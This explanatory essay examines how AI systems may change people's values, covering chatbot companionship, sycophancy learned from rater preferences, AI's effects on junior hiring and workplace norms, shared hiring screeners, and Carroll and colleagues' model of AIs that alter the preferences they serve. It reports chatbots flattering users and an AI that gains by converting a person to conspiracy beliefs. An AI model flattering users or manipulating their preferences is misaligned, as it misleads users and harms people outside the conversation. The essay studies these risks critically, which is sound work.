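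Talking to AI could do harm because the people with the most to gain from it may also find it easiest to stop looking for human company. Jenny.gr reports a Stanford study of 1,131 adults in which those with smaller social circles were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and were more often lonely and dissatisfied with life. They may well have been lonely before they turned to chatbots. Yutong Zhang, one of the researchers, says that AI may not cause people's problems but may not make them happier either.

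Part of the harm also falls on others. A user may feel better after a chatbot takes his side in a quarrel with his brother, but his brother goes without an apology.

### Why user approval produces flattery

Developers commonly train chatbots by having raters pick the better of two replies to the same message. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with users. Fortune (2026) quotes a 2024 paper by Anthropic that found that sycophancy is widespread among AI assistants and attributed it partly to such preferences.

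Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that raters pick the flattering reply 55% of the time. In the standard method, the reward model then scores it higher by

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

In theory, training multiplies the chatbot's odds of flattering by e^(0.2/k), where k measures how firmly the developer holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If k is 0.1, a chatbot that flattered half the time before training will flatter about 88% of the time afterwards, even though raters chose against flattery almost half the time.

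Competition can also reward flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. If three companies each offered one style, the flattering company would win more than half of such users, and the others would have a reason to copy it. Even if every user were pleased with every answer, the companies' ratings would leave out the brother who never got his apology, because he isn't part of the conversation and can't rate it.

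Users' first impressions may exaggerate how much companies gain from training models to be warm. The relationship-seeking models in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost most of their extra appeal within a month, so a company that surveyed users again after four weeks would have less reason to train for warmth. A company that tracked only whether users came back might miss this decline, because attachment grew as the appeal faded. Bad publicity and lawsuits also give companies a reason to restrain flattery. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

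### Which design changes help?

Changing the tone of a flattering reply or labelling it as AI seems to do little to reduce its influence. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery affected people's judgements of a quarrel about as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person, even though they trusted the supposed AI less. Whether the reply was warm or machine-like also made little difference.

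Changing what the chatbot says is more promising. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral version by having the model draft a reply and then, in a second call, remove any approving language. People who used this version were more satisfied with human company than people who used the flattering one. But offering it only as an option might not achieve much, since most people chose the flattering version when they could.

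Developers could also make chatbots less eager to form relationships. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is Llama's normal behaviour and 1 is the strongest steering towards relationship-seeking. The median model released in 2025 was at 0.28, so current models may be fairly close to the peak. However, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions. Removing the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

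In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who talked to the AI by voice were slightly less lonely and dependent than those who typed for as long, but this advantage disappeared with heavy use. Zhao and colleagues would like assistants to encourage contact between people, perhaps by suggesting a colleague who knows the answer, but they haven't tested such an assistant.

### Have the norms of any community changed?

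None of these studies measured whether a community's norms changed. In the trials, individuals assigned to different chatbots, or to none, reported how they felt. *Large Language Lovers* claims that AI companionship is shifting relationship norms, but its evidence comes from people who have AI companions, and a norm also depends on what everyone else expects.

To measure a norm, researchers could give a flattering assistant to some student residences and a neutral one to others. They would ask all the residents, including those who never used their assistant, how quickly a friend should reply, how much disagreement a friendship can take, and how they think their neighbours would answer. A change among the non-users would show that the new expectations had spread.

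If expectations spread, the existing trials may underestimate the effect of AI. Suppose users flattered by AI come to expect more of their friends, and those friends come to expect more of others. If some of the friends are in the control group, that group's standards will rise too, and the difference between the groups will shrink even though the whole community has changed.

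## How does AI change the place of work in people's lives?

Employees and job applicants often deal with AI that somebody else has chosen, whereas people choose their own companion apps. An employer who buys an AI agent usually wants to check invoices or draft reports faster and isn't trying to change employees' values. But thousands of employers making similar decisions can together change which skills people respect, what counts as effort, who teaches beginners and how easily an employee can refuse a request.

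### What work provides besides pay

*The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (Gheaus and Herzog, 2016) names four goods people seek in work besides income: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. A baker can get better at baking, feed the neighbourhood, joke with colleagues and earn a reputation for good bread. People can also find these goods in a choir or a volunteer fire brigade, but most adults spend so much time earning a living that they have little left for anything else.

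AI can affect all four goods without eliminating a single job. A junior accountant in the invented town used to reconcile accounts by hand and now checks the office agent's reconciliations. She may serve more clients, but she gets less practice, has fewer reasons to talk to the colleague at the next desk, and may get less credit when the books balance. Or the agent may take over her dullest tasks and leave her time for clients' harder questions, and she could gain more of all four goods. The same software allows both outcomes, so a lot depends on how her employer redesigns the job.

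### How many employers use AI?

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question and the sample. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts survey results that the bureau published on 22 October 2026. Of American firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% had used AI in some part of their business in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 employees. These figures aren't comparable with the September 2023 figure of 3.7% for all firms, cited in Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, because the bureau broadened its question in November 2025.

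Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

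Employers can also reduce jobs without dismissing anyone. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* describes a survey of small American businesses in which firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay off a worker. This would first affect people who don't yet have a job.

### Is AI keeping young people out of work?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work an LLM could affect and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it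 had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

Older workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. Employers were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, especially in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them. Young people already in exposed jobs weren't leaving more often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge from textbooks and manuals, which beginners rely on, than knowledge gained from experience.

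They describe these findings as early signs, not estimates of what AI has caused. Without adjustments, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduces the difference to 15 points. Adjusting instead for how many people in each occupation went to college reduces it to 9. Adjusting for both, as well as exposure to interest rates, reduces it to 8, and it is no longer statistically significant. The education adjustment is hard to interpret because, if AI mainly replaces what graduates learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect along with the effects of other causes.

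Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. When senior staff work from home, they find it harder to supervise and teach beginners, which makes beginners a worse investment. Jobs that people can do from home also tend to be jobs that AI can affect (rankings of jobs on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77), so a study that looks only at AI may attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

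Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work, considered separately, each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors. When Lambert and Schindler considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

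The economist David Deming also favours the remote-work explanation, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, as he told NPR in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But that timing doesn't explain why the gap kept growing through mid-2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. The two causes may also work together, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* proposes. A firm that has turned a junior job into files and messages for someone working from home has also made that job easier to hand over to software.

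Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points without changing the conclusion.

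This result is compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who hoped to become a data analyst and now works in a shop isn't unemployed. In the payroll data, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. A modest effect would also be hard to see, since graduates' average summer unemployment has ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

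European figures also conflict. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) cites an ifo Institute finding that full-time employment of Germans aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen by 14% since 2022. But Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on young people across the EU. The share of young recruits entering occupations that use AI heavily rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025.

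### Who teaches the beginners?

AI can help beginners learn. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a field study of customer support staff in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity much more than experienced workers', partly by spreading the best workers' practices. A novice can pick up an expert's way of calming an angry customer without meeting the expert. But the novice misses out on having a mentor, and the expert may never hear that anyone learned from her.

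AI may affect whether beginners get hired at all. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed more capacity for entry-level work. Half considered standardised tasks, and half considered complex tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale for the complex tasks. When asked about their real plans, managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers over the next two years, and their hiring of beginners even more. These are stated intentions, and managers may act differently when they have a real vacancy to fill.

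Beginners have traditionally learned complex work by doing simple work. Suppose that training a junior accountant costs £30,000, that her routine work brings in £10,000 during training, and that once trained she is worth £50,000 to whoever employs her. There is a 50% chance that she will then leave for another firm. The firm spends £20,000 to gain £25,000 on average, so it hires her. If an AI agent does the routine work instead, the firm would spend £30,000 to gain £25,000, so it doesn't hire her. The town loses a trained accountant worth £20,000 more than her training would have cost. Each firm would like to hire accountants that other firms have trained, but if no firm trains any, there will eventually be no trained accountants to hire.

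These numbers are invented. Employers could respond by paying beginners less, asking them to commit to staying, or training them with AI. Firms could also share the cost of training, as they do in some apprenticeship schemes.

AI may also change how experienced colleagues work together. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups proposed a more balanced mix.

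The experiment measured the quality of ideas from a short project, so it doesn't show what colleagues would lose by working alone for years. A manager might still conclude from it that one person with AI can replace a pair. Participants who used AI reported more positive emotions, which suggests that working with it doesn't have to feel lonely. But when Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI for two weeks, some went back to brainstorming with their colleagues.

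### Which skills and efforts earn respect?

If AI makes a skill easy to come by, people may admire it less, as happened to some extent with mental arithmetic and neat handwriting. Other skills may gain prestige. In the PYMNTS survey of small businesses, 23% had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, and 14% now earned money by fixing AI's output. According to the Greek business site Newmoney.gr, the consultancy PwC found that entry-level job advertisements in fields exposed to AI were seven times as likely as in 2019 to list skills traditionally linked with senior roles, such as leadership. The site also reports growing interest among young people in trades like plumbing, though it says the cost of university may be part of the reason.

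These figures show what employers and customers pay for. Respect often follows pay, but many people admire nurses more than better-paid brokers.

AI also weakens some signs of effort. A carefully written job application letter is evidence that the applicant is keen only if less keen applicants are less likely to write one. Suppose half of all applicants are keen, and 80% of them write a careful letter, compared with 20% of the rest. Someone who writes a careful letter then has an 80% chance of being keen. If a writing assistant raises the two shares to 95% and 90%, the chance falls to 51%, and the employer learns almost nothing from the letter. The employer may look for other signs of commitment, such as unpaid internships or personal recommendations, which are harder to get for applicants without money or connections.

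Colleagues judge one another's use of AI too. In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll report four experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than employees who got other kinds of help. In a simulated hiring task, managers who didn't use AI were less likely to choose a candidate who did, but managers who often used it preferred such candidates. The norm could therefore reverse as more managers use AI, and an employee who insists on working without it might look lazy or stubborn. For now, the penalty gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, and hiding it makes it harder for colleagues to learn from each other or to agree on what counts as doing one's own work.

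### Bargaining power

An employee can bargain for better conditions if she could easily find another job and her employer would struggle to replace her. AI can make quitting riskier by reducing the number of vacancies, and an employer who could give her tasks to an AI agent loses less if she leaves.

The evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had changed how many young workers they employed rather than their base pay. But Lambert and Schindler cite research in which starting pay for junior positions fell by 6.3% at firms exposed to AI. The economist Joshua Mask reports lower earnings for new workers in jobs suited to remote work and no consistent negative effect of AI exposure (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young*, 2026).

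Pay data can also miss a change in bargaining power. Staff at the accountancy firms could earn the same salary but lose their evenings to the norm of answering clients within a minute. Employees who could easily change jobs might refuse, and the norm might never take hold. If few of them can, new recruits will join an office where everybody already answers clients at ten at night, and they may see this as ordinary professionalism.

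But AI doesn't have to weaken workers as a whole. In the payroll data, employment of people over 40 grew faster in occupations where AI mostly assists people. Some experienced workers may therefore gain bargaining power while beginners lose it, which could strain relations between older and younger coworkers.

### When every employer uses the same screener

When employers use the same screener, a suitable applicant is more likely to be rejected by all of them. Suppose she is suitable for jobs at ten firms, and each firm's screener rejects 40% of suitable applicants. If the screeners make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. If the screeners are identical and are given the same information, they all make the same decision, so the chance is 40%.

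Different screeners can still share blind spots. Suppose half of the suitable applicants each have a 70% chance of being rejected by any given screener, perhaps because they have gaps in their employment history, and the other half each have a 10% chance. The average rejection rate is still 40%.

| Screeners at ten firms | Average number of firms that accept an applicant | Suitable applicants whom all ten reject, per 10,000 |
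|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | 1 |
| Different, with shared blind spots | 6 | 141 |
| Identical | 6 | 4,000 |

An auditor checking any one firm would find the same error rate in all three cases. The firms would notice nothing unusual either, because each accepts as many suitable applicants as before.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. This monoculture can harm employers as well as applicants, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

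In a simplified example, two firms in the town each hire one person, in random order, and one applicant is far better than the rest. A firm's own recruiters identify her as the best half the time, whichever firm chooses first. The screening software identifies her 60% of the time. But if the software misses her for the first firm, it has only a 30% chance of picking her for the second, because both firms use the same ranking.

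| Method | Chance that each firm hires her | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 37.5% | 75% |
| One uses software, one uses recruiters | 45% with software, 35% with recruiters | 80% |
| Both use software | 36% | 72% |

Each firm does better with the software, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both use it, each is less likely to hire the best applicant than if neither did, because the second firm no longer evaluates her independently. The town does best when one firm uses the software and the other keeps its recruiters, but the firm with recruiters would want to switch. With different numbers, the software's accuracy could outweigh the loss of independence, so a monoculture isn't always worse.

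Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of shared failures in commercial AI systems. Stanford researchers examined nine systems, three each for analysing text, images and speech, using 1.7 million data points. They compared how often all the systems failed on the same case with how often they would if their errors were independent. For example, three systems that each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, should all fail on only one case in a thousand. In every setting they studied, the systems succeeded together or failed together more often than independent errors would produce.

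When one company improved its system, the change mostly helped people whom other companies' systems already classified correctly. In a separate test with images of skin conditions, three AI models had the same outcome more often than expected for darker skin, but slightly less often than expected for lighter skin. Dermatologists' diagnoses showed no such difference.

The researchers used hiring as an example but had no hiring data. Systems can also fail together without sharing code or training data, because some cases are harder than others. To measure repeated rejection in hiring, investigators would have to follow the same suitable applicants across many employers and know which screeners the employers used. Such data could also matter in discrimination cases, but employers and software companies rarely publish them.

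Applicants' own stories can't show whether AI is keeping them from getting jobs. An engineering graduate in KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) estimated that she had sent around 450 applications and had about 19 interviews but no offers. A weak job market could easily explain this, and the interviews suggest that screeners didn't reject her everywhere.

Repeated rejection could change how people see themselves. Someone rejected by ten firms will probably assume that each judged her separately, and may give up on the profession. If the firms all used the same AI screener, she has learned little more than she would from one rejection. Applicants who get through will pass on what worked, and when firms share a screener, other applicants all have the same example to imitate. When employers want different things, an unusual applicant has a better chance of finding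 one who likes her as she is.

### From jobs to values

In *Work and Personality* (1983), Kohn and Schooler followed American men over ten years and found that those whose jobs allowed more independent judgement came to value self-direction more. Men who valued self-direction also tended to move into jobs that allowed it. If these findings apply to AI, an agent that leaves an accountant only the checking could make her care less about thinking for herself, while one that takes over the checking could have the opposite effect.

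Economic conditions in early adulthood also seem to have a lasting effect on what people want from work. In *Macroeconomic Conditions When Young Shape Job Preferences for Life* (2023), Cotofan and colleagues compared Americans who grew up in different regions and decades. Those who were young adults in bad economic times prioritized income more for the rest of their lives, while those who were young in good times cared more about meaningful work. If AI does make it harder to start a career, today's graduates may come to care more about pay and less about the other goods that Gheaus and Herzog describe.

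That prediction combines a disputed effect of AI on hiring with a measured effect of hard times on what people want from work. None of the studies of hiring, pay or teamwork above measured how much workers valued achievement, security or benevolence before and after their employers adopted AI. A recession also differs from a change in hiring in some occupations, which still leaves young people other careers to turn to. But expectations of job losses may matter even where jobs haven't disappeared. Newmoney.gr reports that 73% of people under 30 in a Pew survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up 12 percentage points in two years, and some of them may already be choosing their studies with that in mind.

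## When is a change in values a loss?

Values have always changed, often for the better, so a change in values isn't necessarily a loss. Many people once thought slavery was permissible, or even good, and hardly anyone wants those values back. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe surveys in which values differ between generations, partly because people grew up with different degrees of economic security. They also point out that schools and public health campaigns try to change what people want, and few people object to lessons in fairness.

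Asking people whether they like their new values doesn't show whether the change was a loss, because they will judge by those values. Kanwal and Tran also cite experiments in which people who chose one of two options then valued it more and the other less, so people can approve of their new values simply because they have changed.

But the old values aren't a neutral standard either. Nobody chose them from scratch, and some reflect injustice, as when women learn to accept less than men do.

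Suppose that the assistants in the invented town soften every message. "This report is late and full of mistakes" becomes "Thanks for this! I have a few thoughts on timing and details." After ten years, the residents value candour less than they did, and most of them think this is an improvement. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several tests for whether such a change is a loss, and the town does better on some than on others.

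### How did the change come about?

One way to judge a change in values is by how it happened rather than by its result. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann calls a change illegitimate if something seriously impedes people's ability to determine it for themselves and to correct its course. By this test, a resident's change is legitimate if she argued with her friends about tact and decided she had been too harsh, but illegitimate if her feed hid every opposing view.

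Ammann is mainly concerned with systems that both predict and influence what people want. An assistant that orders dinner could improve its predictions by narrowing its user's tastes until he always wants a burger and fries. Even if no one intends harm, his tastes become poorer without his having chosen the change.

A commenter on the essay objected that most recommenders only pick the item that will get a response now, without planning ahead to change anybody. Clickbait may make people less predictable later. The commenter wanted to separate such side effects from influence that is rewarded in training. Ammann accepted the distinction but replied that the pressure towards predictability also comes from the economy in which companies use these systems.

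The town's change is a borderline case. Nobody deceived the residents, who could read each message before sending it. But they approved the messages one at a time and never considered the norm, and no resident could have corrected the norm alone. The change would do better on this test if the assistants had shown what they altered and the residents had discussed whether they liked the result.

The process can't be the only test, because parents teach children to be honest long before the children can weigh the reasons. It can also be hard to tell what kind of process took place. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements vary over time. An AI should follow someone's later answer if she has thought harder about the question, but treat the difference as noise if her answers merely fluctuate. Developers can't choose between these approaches without knowing why her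 answers changed.

### Would people approve on reflection?

We can ask whether people like their new values, but a stricter test is whether they would still approve of them after learning how they acquired them. Kanwal and Tran want AI's influence on preferences to pass this test, among others. The town's residents might well approve, because they remember colleagues who used honesty as an excuse for cruelty. Or they might feel that they had drifted, once they learned that the company had made messages gentler because users rated those messages higher.

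But people reflect with the values they have now, so the residents of ten years ago might have reached a different verdict from the same facts. Regret is easier to observe than reflection, but it misses many cases. Sharma and colleagues gave their automated tool a list of signs that a chatbot had distorted somebody's values, such as a user giving in with "I guess you're right" and later saying the view wasn't really theirs. A contented resident would show no such signs, even if the assistant had greatly changed her values.

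### Could people change back, and does anyone still disagree?

Misjudging a change does less harm if the town can reverse it. Each resident can turn off the smoothing, but once everyone expects gentle messages, the first person to write bluntly will seem hostile. To reverse the change, many residents would have to switch off the smoothing together. Removing a cause also doesn't always undo its effect. For example, X users' opinions did not move back when researchers switched off the ranking algorithm.

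Variety makes it easier to notice a mistake. If a few workplaces in the town stay blunt, residents can see whether those workplaces catch more errors or lose more staff. Younger residents may have nothing to compare their own manners with if every assistant smooths every message.

Neither reversibility nor variety is always good. Few people would want the abolition of slavery to be easy to reverse. A town where a tenth of the residents approve of slavery has more varied values than one where nobody does, but it is worse. A test for variety can also miss a shared shift away from candour.

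### Are people better off?

Economists often infer how well people are doing from whether they get what they choose. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that this inference weakens if AI influences the choices. The stronger the influence, the more we need other evidence, including measures of well-being that don't depend on what people buy or click on. In the town, investigators could look at how well residents sleep, how long quarrels last and how many mistakes reach customers.

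The results would probably be mixed. Anxious residents may sleep better, while a builder may have an accident after ignoring a safety warning that an assistant softened into a suggestion. The paper also argues that a technology's value depends on the institutions around it. A rule that safety warnings must be in plain words could prevent the builder's accident and leave the town's other messages gentle.

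Measures of well-being can't capture everything people care about. Someone may want honest friends even if flattering ones would make her happier. An ethicist can leave such conflicts open, but a developer who trains a system to satisfy people's preferences has to decide which preferences count.

### When an AI changes the preferences it serves

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this decision mathematically. At each step t, the world is in some state sₜ, a person has preferences θₜ, and the AI takes an action aₜ. The action can affect both the next state and the person's next preferences. Let R(s, a; θ) be the rating that a person with preferences θ gives to action a in state s. (The paper's version also lets the rating depend on the next state.) Over H steps, the AI tries to maximise

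R(s₁, a₁; θ) + R(s₂, a₂; θ) + … + R(s_H, a_H; θ)

Because preferences change, θ can vary, and the developer has to decide which θ to use in each term. θ covers anything that affects a person's ratings, including beliefs and moods, so it is broader than "values" in Schwartz's sense.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI then leaves him alone for one step, he returns to his original preferences. The table gives the totals over three steps.

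| Whose preferences count | Always leave Bob alone | Always show the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

An AI that scores each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment will convert him, because two steps at 100 outweigh one at −100. Over only two steps, it would leave him alone, because that scores 20 and converting him scores 0. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be reversed. If an AI can keep the changed person more satisfied, on average, than it could ever keep the original one, then over a long enough period it does best by changing the person.

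Carroll and colleagues give another example, with exactly the same ratings, that challenges the idea that only Bob's original preferences should count. Diana is tired and lying on the couch with her phone, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. If it does anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad it did. Many people would accept the trainer and reject the conspiracy theories, but any formula that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases the same way.

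Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count.

| What the AI maximises or requires | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction by the person's preferences at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction by the person's final preferences | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Satisfaction by the person's initial preferences | People can't change their minds, even for good reasons |
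| Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those preferences, and may still influence them badly |
| Satisfaction at each moment, but without altering how preferences would have developed | The AI often has to do nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | The AI is less capable, and may still use clickbait |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
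| No possible version of the person does worse than without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Current training methods resemble some of the riskier options. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time roughly follow the first row. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers are closer to the second.

Using a person's initial preferences also has a less obvious drawback. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to become a poet, and he will then hate it. The AI would still keep encouraging him, because it considers only his initial preferences. An AI can therefore change a person's preferences, and make that person miserable, by acting on the preferences they started with.

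Choosing one "correct" set of preferences raises the problem of reflection again. Philosophers have described ideal judges who are fully informed, impartial and calm. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such a state, and one of these philosophers, Roderick Firth, thought the ideal judge would have to know everything.

The smoothing assistants raise the same choice. They have probably done harm if judged by the residents' original preferences, but they have done well if judged by the final ones. A developer applying the fourth row would need to know what the residents would have thought of candour if the assistants had never existed.

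That comparison is also misleading when there are several systems. Suppose each resident gets messages through three assistants, any two of which would be enough to make bluntness seem rude. Removing any one assistant would change nothing, so each developer could truthfully report that its system had no influence on the residents' values. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to the changing preferences of a whole society but leave this to future work.

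They conclude that developers will have to choose between making systems too cautious to do much and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. But they think AI systems might learn to make acceptable compromises, as people do when they help friends whose preferences change, without any theory of how to do it.

### How truth and trust can change

So far, we have treated candour as one thing that people can value more or less, but people can also change what they mean by it. Before listing their six mechanisms of moral change, Danaher and Sætra (2022) examined both kinds of change in *Technology and moral change*, using truth and trust as examples. They count a change as moral only if it is a lasting pattern across a wide population that people describe in moral language and respond to with emotions such as guilt or pride.

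People could come to rank truth lower among their values because technology makes it harder to find and easier to do without. They have to sort through more information and more convincing fakes. When truth conflicts with another value, such as belonging to a group, they may then choose truth less often.

Values connected with truth could stay popular but change their meaning. Many people defend free speech because open argument helps expose errors. They might come to value it mainly as a way to express who they are. Holding people accountable might shift from correcting those who get the facts wrong to shaming those who break a group's rules.

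Trust could change in similar ways. A tourist who once would have asked a stranger for directions now looks at a map on her phone. The map is reliable, but Danaher and Sætra argue that trusting a person also expresses respect for their honesty and competence. If machines provide most of the practical benefits of trust, people may see less need to trust one another. Or they may start to think of one another as machines, so that trusting a friend means little more than expecting them to be reliable.

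Scarcity can also strengthen a value. Some online communities have made the pursuit of truth part of their identity, perhaps because truth has become harder to find. Asking a person for advice when a machine would do may also become a stronger sign of respect. The two changes can work against each other, because people who associate machines with disinformation may be reluctant to rely on them instead of on other people.

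Danaher and Sætra wrote the paper a few months before ChatGPT's release and say that some of the changes are speculative. Their evidence is mostly examples, such as disputes over speech on university campuses, which have political causes as well as technological ones. The paper is therefore more useful for recognising a change than for showing that one has happened.

For the town, the distinction affects what a survey could find. If residents rank candour below harmony, a question about how important candour is should reveal it. But suppose "candid" has come to describe any message in which the assistant kept a mild criticism. Residents may then say candour matters as much as ever, even though hardly anyone tells unwelcome truths. To detect this, researchers would have to ask about specific cases, such as what a good colleague should say about a bad report.

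### Could AI bring moral progress?

Some changes in values that look like losses to us may be progress, because they correct our moral mistakes. Our ancestors made serious moral mistakes with full confidence, and we are very unlikely to be the first generation to make none. A policy of protecting today's values would therefore also preserve the ones that are wrong.

Technology has also improved behaviour without anyone planning it. Danaher and Sætra describe research by Stephen Barley, who found that car salespeople became more honest after the internet let customers compare prices. AI could do the same on a larger scale by explaining unfamiliar points of view, helping people argue their case and making it harder to exploit ignorance. Carroll and colleagues point out that some systems, such as AI tutors and therapy chatbots, exist to influence people for the better.

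Even the decline of candour might be progress. In many workplaces, a manager can safely be blunt but a cleaner can't, so the old norm may have excused rudeness by powerful people. If smoothing makes everyone speak to the cleaner as carefully as they speak to the manager, the residents may have discovered that the candour they used to admire was partly a privilege of the powerful.

The main reply is that unplanned change may bring progress but can't be relied on to do so. The salespeople became more honest because customers could check what they said. An assistant that companies select for ratings, engagement or profit will improve people's values only where better values happen to raise those figures. By contrast, campaigners against slavery gave reasons that others could examine, and spent decades answering objections.

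Trivedi and colleagues go further, arguing that even if an AI could predict every effect of its actions, people would still need recognised ways to challenge important decisions. People in the town never had an occasion to challenge the new norm, because nobody proposed it or had to defend it.

But nobody chose the old norm either, so an unplanned origin isn't enough to condemn the new one. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative, thought that existing customs often contain wisdom that no single generation can fully grasp. That is a reason to be careful about changing customs, but defenders of slavery could have said the same, so inherited customs need checking, as unplanned changes do.

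A calculation with invented numbers shows how much checking can achieve. Suppose that AI causes ten changes in a society's values, five good and five bad. If the society undoes 70% of the bad changes and mistakenly undoes 10% of the good ones, it keeps 4.5 good changes and 1.5 bad ones on average, instead of five of each. People need to be able to recognise mistakes and say so, but they don't need to know in advance which changes are good.

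This makes the town's loss of candour more worrying than, say, a change in its taste in music. Residents who no longer tell each other unwelcome truths will be slower to notice when other changes have gone wrong, including changes that the assistants caused. They could keep most of the benefits of gentler messages while staying blunt where they most need to be, such as in safety reports, council meetings and reviews of the assistants.

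## Who is morally responsible when many systems each contributed a little?

Suppose that the residents of the invented town look back over ten years and agree that they have come to care less about one another, and that this is a real loss. The feed ranker, the writing assistant, the companion app, the hiring screener and the office agent all did what their makers and users wanted, and each pushed slightly in the same direction. The residents find no one who acted maliciously. They may want to know whom to blame and who should put things right, and the answers can differ.

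### The usual conditions for blame

We usually blame people for an outcome only if they helped to cause it, knew or should have known what they were doing, and could have acted otherwise. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) combines the last two conditions into one, that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

All three conditions are weaker in the town. The companion app's developer can say that the other four systems would have reduced benevolence anyway. She can add that she tested the app, that its users felt less lonely, and that nobody tested all five systems together. An accountancy firm whose agent answers clients within a minute can say that it would have lost them if it had replied more slowly.

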